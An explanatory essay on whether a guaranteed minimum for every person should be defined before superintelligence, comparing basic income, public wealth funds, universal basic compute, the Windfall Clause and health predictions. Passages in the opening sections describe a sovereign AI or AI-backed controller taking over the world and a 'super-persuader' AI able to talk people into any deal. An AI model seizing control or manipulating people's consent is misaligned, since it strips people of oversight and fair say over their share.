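# Should a minimum acceptable future be defined before superintelligence arrives?

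## What is a floor, and why set one before superintelligence arrives?

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a floor is a stated minimum that every person must receive for a future to count as acceptable. It may be an income, a share in companies, medical care, a set of rights or some mixture. The idea is part of a wider discussion about who will benefit if AI does most of the world's work. Supporters want to set the minimum before anyone has the power to decide what everyone else gets.

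That power would come from superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as any intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A chess computer does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. A company or the scientific community can do things no individual can, but it does not qualify either because it is not a single mind. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and forecasts of its arrival vary widely. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Superintelligence would have to be more capable than that, but it could follow soon after. Bostrom thought the last stretch might take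 days rather than years. The transition is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence and the distribution of power and wealth is settled.

A controller is the person, group, company, state or AI whose decisions a superintelligence carries out and nobody else can overrule. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) describes two ways one could arise. In the first, an AI that reliably follows its operator's intent takes over the world, and what happens next depends on the operator's character. In the second, the AI follows an impersonal system of values instead. The AI itself is then sovereign, and the outcome depends on what those values are and whether they stay stable over very long periods. Borretti also includes futures with many superintelligences and futures with none, so a controller is only a possibility.

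A controller's offer is whatever it promises or gives to everyone else. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) collects remarks by leaders of AI companies that resemble such offers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, long-term income support will probably be necessary, and that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it. Elon Musk predicts "universal high income" and sees no need to save money. Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough, and prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give citizens a stake in what AI produces. None of the three is a controller, and Amodei is describing a policy for governments to adopt. The remarks Knight quotes include no amounts, so nobody can tell from them whether a "high" income would be generous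 or miserly relative to the size of the economy.

### A minimum for every person in every good

Formally, a floor sets a minimum *mⱼ* for each good *j* that matters. If *xᵢⱼ* is the amount of good *j* that person *i* receives, an offer passes when *xᵢⱼ* ≥ *mⱼ* for every person and every good. The offer fails if even one person falls short in one good, and no surplus of other goods or for other people can make up for that shortfall.

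Suppose a world has three people and a floor with two minimums, an income of $40,000 a year and a medical care score of 80 out of 100.

| Offer | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High average | $580,000; care 100 | $300,000; care 100 | $20,000; care 90 | $300,000 | Fails on C's income |
| Equal split | $30,000; care 80 | $30,000; care 80 | $30,000; care 80 | $30,000 | Fails on everyone's income |
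| Rich but patchy | $400,000; care 100 | $400,000; care 100 | $400,000; care 60 | $400,000 | Fails on C's care |
| Unequal but sufficient | $500,000; care 100 | $60,000; care 90 | $40,000; care 80 | $200,000 | Passes |

The high-average offer pays out 50% more than the offer that passes, but it fails because C gets only $20,000. The equal split leaves all three people short of the floor. The patchy offer gives C ten times the required income, but C still lacks care. (If C could buy the missing care, this failure wouldn't matter in practice, so it makes most sense to list separately the things a controller could withhold at any price.) The offer that passes gives A more than twelve times what C gets. Someone who cares about equality may object to that, and the floor doesn't settle the dispute, because it separates acceptable offers from unacceptable ones without ranking the acceptable ones.

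This test is closest to the sufficiency view in ethics, which holds that the most important thing is for everyone to have enough, not for everyone to have the same. Egalitarians can also use a floor, as the first of several demands.

A floor also differs from a description of an ideal society, which sets out what to aim for. In *Stratified utopia*, a text on the discussion forum LessWrong, for example, everyday human values get the resources near Earth and more exotic values get the distant galaxies. The passing offer in the table, by contrast, is compatible with almost any way of life for A, B and C, including some dreary ones. Because a floor leaves so much open, people are more likely to agree on it. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about futures to avoid, arguing that people can agree almost universally on what to rule out even while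 they disagree about which future to aim for.

A floor also differs from a minimum acceptable offer, which in bargaining theory is the smallest offer a party would accept. That amount depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. Someone who would otherwise be destitute may accept very little. If superintelligence leaves most people with nothing to bargain with, their minimum acceptable offer could drop close to zero while the floor they set stays the same. People can therefore be willing to accept an offer that falls below the floor.

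### The argument in six steps

The argument for writing a floor early is a reconstruction from several works, none of which states the whole of it.

1. A controller may be able to decide what everyone else receives.
2. People tend to judge an offer by comparing it with their present lives.
3. An offer far better than the present may still be a tiny part of what is feasible.
4. A minimum that people write beforehand is a standard the controller did not set.
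5. Having that standard changes what a controller offers or what people accept.
6. So people should write it now.

The research organisation Forethought supplies a mechanism for the first step. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that human labour soon becomes worthless once AI can do the same work (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the board). Whoever can spend most on computing power then has access to more thinking ability than anyone else, and developers could in principle align an entire army and economy to one person. Today, workers who can strike and soldiers who can refuse orders limit what rulers do. One reader replied that many people own investments, which would go on paying after wages stopped, but that helps only while somebody can enforce property rights against the person in control. Bostrom, Dafoe and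 Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider the limiting case in which one nation, organisation or individual owns and controls everything, without calling it likely. They claim that extreme concentration is more likely during a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times, which is enough to support a premise about what may happen.

The second step is a claim about psychology, and a small case from 2026 shows how it could work. OpenAI's charitable foundation, worth over $100 billion, promised to spend less than 1% of that in the year. *AI 161 Part 2*, a post on LessWrong, dismisses the offer as "mostly nothing". The journalist Kelsey Piper welcomed it, which the post explains by saying that Piper had expected nothing at all. They judged the same sum differently because they compared it with different things. But Piper compared it with an expectation, not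 with a present standard of living, and one disagreement between two writers cannot show how most people would judge.

The third step depends on the size of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy in space that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach. *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, another LessWrong essay, puts it at about 4 billion galaxies and describes a future in which humanity lives very well on a tiny sliver of them while AIs keep the rest. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are reachable. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that comes to between 125 million and 12.5 billion stars each. A controller who gave every person the full output of one star would give them more wealth than anyone in history has had, but less than a hundred-millionth of an equal share. Those people would be shortchanged, because the offer would improve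 on the present but fall far below what was feasible or owed.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves open whether anyone should mind. In the LessWrong essay, the sliver is a problem because matter limits computation, so a small allotment caps how far human minds could grow and how long their civilisation could last. Someone who wants a long, comfortable and recognisably human life would reach those limits late or never. The floor must also be low enough for everyone to have it at once. *Carving up the future* playfully opens with "Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies", but 3 galaxies is about six times each living person's equal share of 4 billion galaxies.

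Setting a minimum beforehand lets someone other than the future controller choose the standard. This matters because people might later be persuaded to accept less. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost any unaided person into almost any deal. Consent would then no longer be good evidence that a deal is fair, and they suggest that it should perhaps count only when the person had a qualified AI adviser. A floor written before such systems exist could offer some of the same protection by recording what people thought was enough before anyone tried to change their minds. A super-persuader could still try to convince them to abandon it.

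The argument depends most on its fifth step, a claim about cause and effect that could be false even if everything before it is true. *Carving up the future* comes nearest to defending it. The essay recommends "seed documents", drafts of principles that negotiators could borrow from when they are short of time. Such drafts might also serve as Schelling points, options on which people converge because each expects the others to. Its warning example is the treaty of 1494, in which Spain and Portugal divided the Americas between them within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps and no agreement that a new continent existed. Its hopeful example is the first Geneva Convention. A Swiss businessman who had come upon the aftermath of a battle wrote a book with concrete proposals, a committee of five took them up, and an international conference followed. The case shows that an outsider's draft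 can reach a treaty, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the drafts that went nowhere. Stating a minimum might also backfire, if a controller treated it as all that it needed to give.

The best reason to set a floor early comes from Bostrom and colleagues' discussion of the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. People are in a similar position now, because nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, or where. An extra dollar matters less to a person the richer they are, so most people should prefer a scheme that spreads the gains to a gamble on being the winner. Similarly, most would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Once the winner is known, they no longer have this reason to share.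 In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also ask which problems people can leave for a friendly superintelligence to solve later, and they count windows of opportunity that close early among the reasons not to leave everything.

Drafting early risks getting the rules wrong. People in 1494 would have written bad rules for the Americas however good their intentions. *Carving up the future* acknowledges this risk, arguing that it is too soon to divide the solar system and proposing only a baseline. The risk is a reason to keep the floor to a short list of minimums that later generations can raise.

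Critics make two main objections. The first is that a written minimum does not bind a controller whom nobody can overrule. The second is that talk of shares distracts from governance. These critics argue that people who receive plenty from a ruler they cannot check still live under domination, and that checks and balances should be built into a project of the kind Forethought describes before it succeeds.

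### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a floor is older than the term. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argued that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share in what a superintelligence provides. He reasoned that if the benefits are vast enough, their exact distribution matters less than making sure that "everybody gets at least some significant share", because even a tiny share would then guarantee a very long and very good life. He warned that developers might build the machine to serve only a small group, such as its creators or whoever commissioned it. Bostrom was advising designers on which goal to give a machine, and did not propose that the public draw up a list and hold the designers to it.

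The longer treatment by Bostrom and colleagues began in 2016 as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. Desiderata are qualities one wants a policy to have. The paper examines how the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift a person's views, whatever those views are now, without arguing for any one moral theory. For instance, however much someone cares about redistribution today, there may be reasons to care more when it becomes very cheap. The paper calls this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical picture of an arrow at every point showing which way to move.

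One reason to set a floor is that the transition to superintelligence might kill everyone, including people who took no part in it and never agreed to it. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI shares that danger, so fairness requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. The paper generalises this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the dangers that others impose on them, especially when compensation would be impossible after the harm. It also cautions that useful experiments would stop if innovators had to pay for the risks they create but got no credit for the benefits they spread.

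The argument makes a strong case for including everybody alive at the transition, regardless of nationality, merit or contribution. It is weaker on how much they should get, because "commensurate" doesn't specify an amount, and working one out would require putting a price on a chance of extinction. The argument can also persuade only people who already accept the fairness norm, as the authors acknowledge.

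Abundance provides another argument for a floor. Suppose the world economy grew until 5% of its output could give every person $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. On the paper's figures, the economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which is about six doublings. A guaranteed income would then be easier to defend than it is now, because it would give people more and take a smaller share of output. For an extremely rich state, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% could matter more than the difference between 0.1% and 10%. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want most of all to minimise the chance that generosity ends up at zero, and they want "a guaranteed floor that is significantly above the zero level". They call this aim epsilon-magnanimity, after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

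This is probably the first use of "floor" in this sense. It appears in the 2018 version of the paper, which Oxford University Press published in 2020. According to a reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, the 2016 paper was significantly edited in 2018, so the original may not have used the word. The floor in the paper is a property that a good outcome should have. The paper does not propose that ordinary people write down a minimum and test a controller's offer against it, as the fourth and fifth steps of the argument require.

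The Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), part of a series on the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, invited readers to consider how the benefits of AI could spread across the world rather than stay with the handful of people who developed it, but it set no minimum. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a current campaign with more than 1,000 signatories, calls for a "permanent, unconditional income floor". Bostrom and colleagues base their claim on the risk people are exposed to, while the pledge bases its claim on what people contributed. It argues that everyone has a right to a dividend because AI learned from everyone's words, pictures and songs and drew on taxpayer-funded research. It is harder to show that a village girl who has never been online contributed to AI than that she is exposed to an extinction risk.

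*Carving up the future* sets a floor by listing futures to rule out, rather than an income or goods to guarantee. These futures include immortal sadistic dictators, a single stagnant culture everywhere forever, and people being forced to go on living against their will. A floor defined by what each person must have can cover some of this, since it can include a right to leave a community or to end one's own life alongside an income. A ban on a single culture everywhere is harder to include, because it concerns the whole world rather than what any one person receives.

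## What money, shares or computing power would a floor guarantee?

Economic minimums are the easiest to write down, because money, shares and computing power are all measurable. Politicians and AI companies have proposed many plans for sharing AI wealth since the spring of 2026, but few state an amount that a person could count on. Most promise a fraction of something whose future size nobody knows, and some promise only that people will benefit.

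### Levels, shares and benefits

A fixed level is an amount that each person gets regardless of how the economy does, such as $3,000 a year after inflation. A fixed share is a fraction of something that can grow or shrink, such as 20% of world output or 5% of a company's stock. A promise of benefits specifies neither. For example, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) repeats the company's aim "to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone". Anything from a slightly better chatbot to a life of luxury for everyone would meet that description, so it would be very hard to show that the company had fallen short.

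A guaranteed level of income and a guaranteed share of output differ little when the economy grows slowly, but enormously when it grows fast. Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and there are 8 billion people, or $15,000 per person. (Later examples also use these round figures.) One controller promises everyone $3,000 a year. Another promises to divide 20% of output equally among everyone. At first, both pay the same amount. Then the economy grows by 30% a year for ten years, while prices and population stay constant.

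| Years of growth | Output per person | Fixed sum | Fixed sum as part of output | 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15,000 | $3,000 | 20% | $3,000 |
| 1 | $19,500 | $3,000 | 15.4% | $3,900 |
| 5 | $55,700 | $3,000 | 5.4% | $11,100 |
| 10 | $206,800 | $3,000 | 1.5% | $41,400 |

After ten years the share pays almost 14 times as much as the fixed sum. People on the fixed sum could be shortchanged even though the first controller has kept its promise, because their payments have gone from a fifth of output to less than a sixtieth. If output grew by only 3% a year, the share would pay about $4,030 after ten years, a third more than the fixed sum.

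Unlike a fixed sum, a share falls when output falls. If output fell by 40% at the start, the 20% share would pay $1,800, while the fixed sum would still be $3,000 and the first controller would need a third of all output to pay it. Choosing a share over a fixed sum therefore moves the risk of bad years from the payer to the recipients. Even in the boom, the share doesn't reach the $40,000 minimum from the earlier three-person example until the tenth year, so someone who needs that much to live on would receive too little for the first nine.

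### Basic income

Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, describes universal basic income as a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, whatever their employment status or wealth. The government funds it through taxes. In its pure form, payments start when the law takes effect and don't depend on a trigger such as job loss.

Dario Amodei's version does have a trigger, since he would turn to it if AI permanently lowered the demand for labour. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that he also wants tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. He expects fast growth to create the tax base. Somebody would have to decide that the fall in demand was permanent, and economists could argue over that for years while people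 waited. The passage that Knight quotes also refers to income support for "a significant fraction of the labor force", which is narrower than everyone, although Amodei names universal basic income as one way to provide it.

Elon Musk's "universal high income" would also come from the government, as Mureithi describes it. Whether it differs from a basic income depends on how the law sets the amount. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI treat basic income as a given share of a country's output, and note that "universal high income" might be the better name if output is exploding. A law could instead set basic income at a fixed level, such as $1,000 a month. If the two payments started out equal, the share of output would be worth about 14 times as much as the fixed payment after a decade of 30% annual growth, so supporters can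 agree on the policy's name while wanting very different payments.

Mureithi also reports the futurist Martin Ford's economic argument for paying people. Most consumers get their purchasing power from wages, so if jobs stop providing it, something else must, or businesses will have nobody to sell to. Companies therefore have a reason to support a basic income as long as they depend on selling to the public, but a controller whose machines can make whatever it wants without customers has much less reason to do so.

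### Cash, services or capital

People who receive cash don't own the capital that produces it, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that would generate most income once human labour no longer did. Trammell and Ho think this is the main difference between the proposals, and they arrange them by how much control each gives citizens over that capital. The table follows their comparison and adds whether each form would keep pace with growth.

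| What people get | Who controls the capital | Selling and borrowing | Keeps pace with growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash (basic income) | Its present owners, under laws that citizens vote on | No asset to sell; the state might limit borrowing against future payments | Only if the law sets it as a percentage of output |
| Free services | Its present owners, under the same laws | No asset to sell | Only if the state keeps improving the services |
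| Dividends from a state-owned fund | The state, as a shareholder | Citizens hold no shares that they could sell | As far as the fund's investments do |
| Their own shares (basic capital) | Each citizen, as a shareholder | Possible, unless the law restricts it | As far as those particular shares do |

Free services, or universal basic services, would extend the welfare states of Norway and Sweden to all basic needs, including food and housing. Of the four, they come closest to guaranteeing a fixed level, because a home or a meal meets the same need even when stock prices fall. But a government could leave the services unchanged for decades while everything around them improved.

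Under universal basic capital, the government would give each person assets, such as units in a fund that holds the whole stock market or shares in AI companies. People would live off the dividends. A shareholder has an advantage over someone who relies on tax-funded payments, because a company that moves abroad can escape a tax but still owes its shareholders dividends. Shares may also carry votes, which give their owners some say in what the company does.

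Basic capital could fail as a floor if people are allowed to sell it. Someone given shares worth $20,600 might sell them at once and spend the money. If the shares had grown with the economy at 30% a year, they would have been worth about $284,000 ten years later. People with debts or sick relatives would be most likely to sell early, so the assets would gradually return to those who were already rich. A ban on selling would prevent that, but owners then couldn't draw on their shares in an emergency.

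Trammell and Ho offer three reasons to give people capital instead of cash they could use to buy it. People might save too little, partly because they grew up in a world where they could live by working. Concentrated ownership might also endanger everyone else, since the wealthiest could turn their resources into political power in a world of self-replicating autonomous drones. And a large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, or buy into private companies that small investors can't. The usual argument for cash is that people can decide for themselves what they need.

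The comparison stems from a worry that states will stop paying people whose work they no longer need. The welfare state grew up when employers wanted literate, healthy workers, and those workers could strike. Trammell and Ho therefore consider an extreme form of basic capital in which each citizen owns valuable equipment and a switch that can shut it down or even destroy it, so that citizens can withhold it much as workers withhold their labour. They acknowledge that this may sound cartoonish and would be dangerous if done badly. They also give the counterargument that rich countries already pay large sums to the elderly and the disabled, whose labour is not considered very valuable. That is a fair reply, but those countries still depend on the work and taxes of most of their other citizens, so they have not yet faced a future in which they no longer need most people's work.

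Giving people shares would not guarantee them a minimum amount of wealth either, because a law that gives somebody 100 shares can't guarantee what they will be worth. A one-time handout of stock in today's AI companies would also exclude any company founded later, and one of those might build superintelligence.

### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund, or sovereign wealth fund, is a pool of investments that a state owns. Alaska's pays dividends to residents, while Norway's pays for public services. In April 2026, in a document on how society should prepare for superintelligence, OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Gardels reprints the passage in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could hold diversified, long-term investments in both AI companies and the wider set of firms that use AI, and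 returns "could be distributed directly to citizens".

OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to start the fund, so who would pay is undecided. The proposal also has no trigger, payout rate or minimum payment. A citizen could not tell from it what next year's payment would be, even if a government adopted it word for word. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that presents the document, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers them as a starting point for discussion.

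Gardels cites a more specific proposal from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, under which companies above a certain valuation would give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If companies issued new stock to do this and the fund kept all of it, the fund would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

A much smaller figure came up in July 2026, when OpenAI was in early talks about public ownership and had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the reported range at 1% to 5% and describes the stake as a donation that would start the fund without taxpayers' money. Altman suggested that every leading AI company should do the same, according to the blog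 post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. The post calls the offer a bad bargain, arguing that a 5% share either rests on hype about what the companies will be worth or is far too little to cover the damage they do.

On June 18, 2026, the office of Bernie Sanders, a US senator from Vermont, announced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies in a one-time tax and put it in a sovereign wealth fund (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with $200 million in annual sales, and Newsday adds that any new AI company would owe it on reaching that threshold. A seven-person commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year would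 give every American more than $1,000.

The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million Americans. At the same valuations, the yearly payment would be about $103 if all the companies gave away 5% of their stock, and about $21 if they gave away 1%. Altman's 2.5% levy would yield about $460 after ten years. These figures assume that the companies' value stays the same, though all these plans appeal mainly because people expect it to rise.

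Altman told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but that 50% was too much, Munis reports. President Trump has also proposed that the government take a direct stake, without saying how large. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the equity into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. By mid-2026, a socialist senator, a Republican administration and the head of OpenAI all favoured some public stake and disagreed mostly about its size and who should hold it.

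Wilkins argues in *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* that OpenAI would tie the public's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts, and that people who need healthcare, food and housing can't wait for a good quarter. This is the main criticism of such funds as floors, but it is partly unfair to OpenAI's version, which would hold a broad range of firms and so would lose less in a bust than a fund of AI stock alone. Still, diversification makes a fall in value less likely but doesn't guarantee a minimum payment.

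The criticism applies with more force to Sanders's fund, which would hold only AI companies. If the fund's value halved, a family that had come to rely on four cheques of $1,030 would lose more than $2,000 a year. Sanders told reporters that the public could not lose money because it would get the stock without buying it, but that is true only of the purchase price. The companies may also have no profits to pay out. Munis notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, among the most valuable AI companies, were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill. A fund can still pay people by selling stock, but if it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would have only about 60% of the original number left after a decade.

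Who gets paid is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks a floor should include everybody alive at the transition. Sanders's fund would pay Americans. So would the "AI dividend" proposed by James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas. His plan would give every citizen a piece of the AI companies, as Knight reported in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (2026). In August the British MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). A village girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing from the American plans. If Sanders's $350 billion were divided among all 8 billion people, each would receive about $44 a year.

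More detailed proposals may follow. OpenAI announced in August that it would divide $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, among 14 independent projects. In one, the European Centre for International Political Economy will compare employee ownership, citizen investment, pension-based ownership and social wealth funds. Results are due in 2027.

### Universal basic compute

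Altman has also suggested universal basic compute, which would give people an allotment of computing power. They could use it to run an AI for their own purposes or, if the rules allowed, rent it out. The version Knight reports doesn't specify who would pay for it, what would trigger it or how much computing power people would get.

If computing power grew faster than output, the choice between guaranteeing a fixed level and guaranteeing a share would matter even more for computing power than for money. Suppose the world's computing power doubled every year, and each person had a fixed amount, set at an equal share of the starting total. After ten years, that amount would be about a thousandth of an equal share. It might still do more for its owner every year, because better software gets more work out of the same chips. But the income from renting it out would probably shrink, since renters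 could get the same work done anywhere.

Computing power also differs from cash in that somebody else has to keep supplying it. It comes from a data centre run by a company or a state, and it is of little use without a good model. The terms for access to models in OpenAI's policy document are modest. The Decoder reports that the document treats access to AI, like literacy or electricity, as a condition of taking part in the economy. But most people pay for their electricity, and a grid connection doesn't entitle them to any particular amount. In the text that Gardels reprints, OpenAI adds that participation should depend on useful, affordable AI, not on access to the most powerful models. A controller could meet those terms while keeping a vastly more capable system for itself.

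### The Windfall Clause

The oldest and most exact of the proposals comes from O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) in *The Windfall Clause*. They suggested that AI companies sign a contract, well before any of them is close to enormous profits, to give away a rising share of those profits if they ever make them. They define a windfall as a yearly profit, before income tax, of at least about 1% of gross world product, which is the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would pay a distributor, an organisation that spends the money for the common good.

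The payment works like an income tax with brackets, except that the brackets are fractions of world output. O’Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and not as a firm proposal:

| Part of the profit, as a percentage of world output | Rate on that part |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profit equals 5% of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, a hundredth of the next 0.9% (0.009% of world output) and a fifth of the remaining 4% (0.8% of world output). The total is 0.809% of world output, or about 16% of the company's profit. For any profit of *p* per cent of world output between 1 and 10, the company would owe 0.009 + 0.2(*p* − 1) per cent of world output.

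With world output at $120 trillion, this company would make $6 trillion and give away about $971 billion. An equal split among 8 billion people would give each person about $121 per year. The next table shows the same calculation for smaller and larger profits.

| Profit as part of world output | Payment as part of world output | Payment as part of profit | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
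| 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% | $1.35 |
| 2% | 0.209% | 10.5% | $31 |
| 5% | 0.809% | 16.2% | $121 |
| 10% | 1.809% | 18.1% | $271 |
| 50% | 21.809% | 43.6% | $3,271 |

$121 a year is tiny beside a minimum of $40,000. For a company at 5% to pay everybody $40,000 under these rates, the world economy would have to be about 330 times its assumed size, which would take 22 years of growth at 30%. But the amounts would rise with the world economy because everything is defined relative to output. The aim was to avoid a dollar threshold that looks huge when the company signs but is ordinary by the time it pays.

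The 1% rate on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It would get companies into the habit of paying before much was at stake, and it would help show in court that they had meant to be bound. A company just over the 1% line pays the 20% rate only on the excess, so it always keeps more by earning more. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1% of world output, and Apple stood at about 0.06%. They found no company in history that had reached 1%.

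A company might sign the pledge while a windfall is unlikely, because signing then costs little. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, gives the example of a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when world output is projected to be $268 trillion. The company would then owe about $488 billion a year. After allowing for the long wait and the 99% chance of owing nothing, the paper values the pledge at about $650 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. This comparison makes the pledge look more expensive than it is, because it sets the cost of a permanent commitment against a single year's donations. The expected cost rises as a windfall becomes more likely, so a company that now expects to build superintelligence has much more to lose by signing than one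 that doubted it in 2019.

Whether the pledge would protect ordinary people depends on how profits are divided among companies. If ten companies each earned 0.5% of world output, they would together earn as much as the single company at 5%, but they would owe a total of only 0.04% of output, or $6 per person instead of $121. If fifty companies each earned 0.1%, they would owe nothing. The brackets make sense for addressing extreme concentration, which was the concern of O'Keefe and colleagues. But people who had lost their jobs would be no better off if the profits went to fifty companies instead of one.

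The definition of profit leaves another gap. Spending on research and salaries lowers a company's profit in the same year, and spending on its own data centres lowers it over several years, as the company writes off their cost. A company that keeps expanding could therefore take in vast sums and report much less profit, and the report recognises that companies might make unnecessary investments to keep their payments down. Smooth brackets reduce that temptation, but they don't address heavy spending by a company that wants to grow. The report considers variants that would close some of the gap. A payment based on stock market value is harder to manipulate, though a company might owe it in a year with no profit. A company could also issue new shares to a charity once its profits passed a threshold, or cap what each investor may earn, as OpenAI did at first.

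The Clause also leaves open who gets the money. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether countries should receive equal amounts, whether the money should go out per person, and whether poorer countries should get more or get it sooner, but they leave these questions to later negotiation. No one would therefore be entitled to the $121 that an equal division would yield. A distributor that aimed to do the most good per dollar might spend everything on the poorest billion people. That could be a better use of the money, but the other 7 billion would receive no payment.

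One alternative is to tax the windfall. The 2019 paper accepts that taxation might be better overall, and would allow a clause to relieve companies whose combined burden became too heavy. It argues that a private contract needs the agreement of only one company at a time, not a political majority, and that the money can cross borders. The second advantage matters more for a floor, because a national tax mainly serves the nation that collects it. Of the detailed plans described here, only the Windfall Clause was designed for the whole world.

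### Guaranteeing whichever is larger

A floor can combine a level with a share by promising each person the larger of *m* and *sY/N*, where *m* is a fixed sum, *s* the share, *Y* world output and *N* the number of people. With the earlier numbers, everyone would receive $3,000 in the bad year, when the 20% share was worth $1,800, and $41,400 after ten years of rapid growth. The fixed sum protects people who need the money to live, and the share keeps them from falling ever further behind.

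The combination is harder to pay for than either part. After a 40% fall in output, making up the $1,200 shortfall for each of 8 billion people would take $9.6 trillion, and a wealth fund that held shares would probably have lost value at the same time. The payer would need either reserves that hold their value when the economy shrinks or a fixed sum low enough to afford in the worst year the guarantee is meant to cover.

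The value of a guaranteed share also depends on what it is a share of. A controller can reduce a company's reported profits by spending more on research and expansion, and can choose which company earns them. World output is harder to reduce in these ways because it counts what all companies produce, whatever profit they report.

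## What would a floor guarantee besides money?

Money can buy only what somebody is willing to sell, and a controller might keep the best treatments or all of space for itself. So a floor might also include health, a claim on natural resources and the freedom to live without advanced AI. Political rights are another obvious candidate, though they raise the separate question of who governs.

### Cures for disease

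The best-known predictions about AI and health come from *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), in which Anthropic's chief executive guessed that powerful AI could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies.

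He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. He concludes that a shortage of talent is the main constraint, so millions of artificial biologists could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doubts they could raise it a hundredfold, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat them.

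*Dario Amodei's Vision* (Losey, 2024) reproduces Amodei's specific predictions, which include prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, elimination of most cancer, effective cures for genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, better treatment of most other ailments, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Amodei calls the longer lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. That trend is a weak guide, since much of the rise came from preventing childhood deaths, a gain that can't be repeated.

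A prediction becomes a guarantee only when somebody fills in four terms.

| Term | What Amodei has said | What a guarantee would need |
|---|---|---|
| Which diseases? | "Most" cancer, "nearly all" natural infections | A list, with a measure for each disease |
| By when? | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | A calendar date, or a test for whether powerful AI has arrived |
| For whom? | Everyone, though poorer countries may lag | A population and a maximum delay |
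| Who is at fault? | AI companies, for promises not yet kept | A party that owes something, and what it owes |

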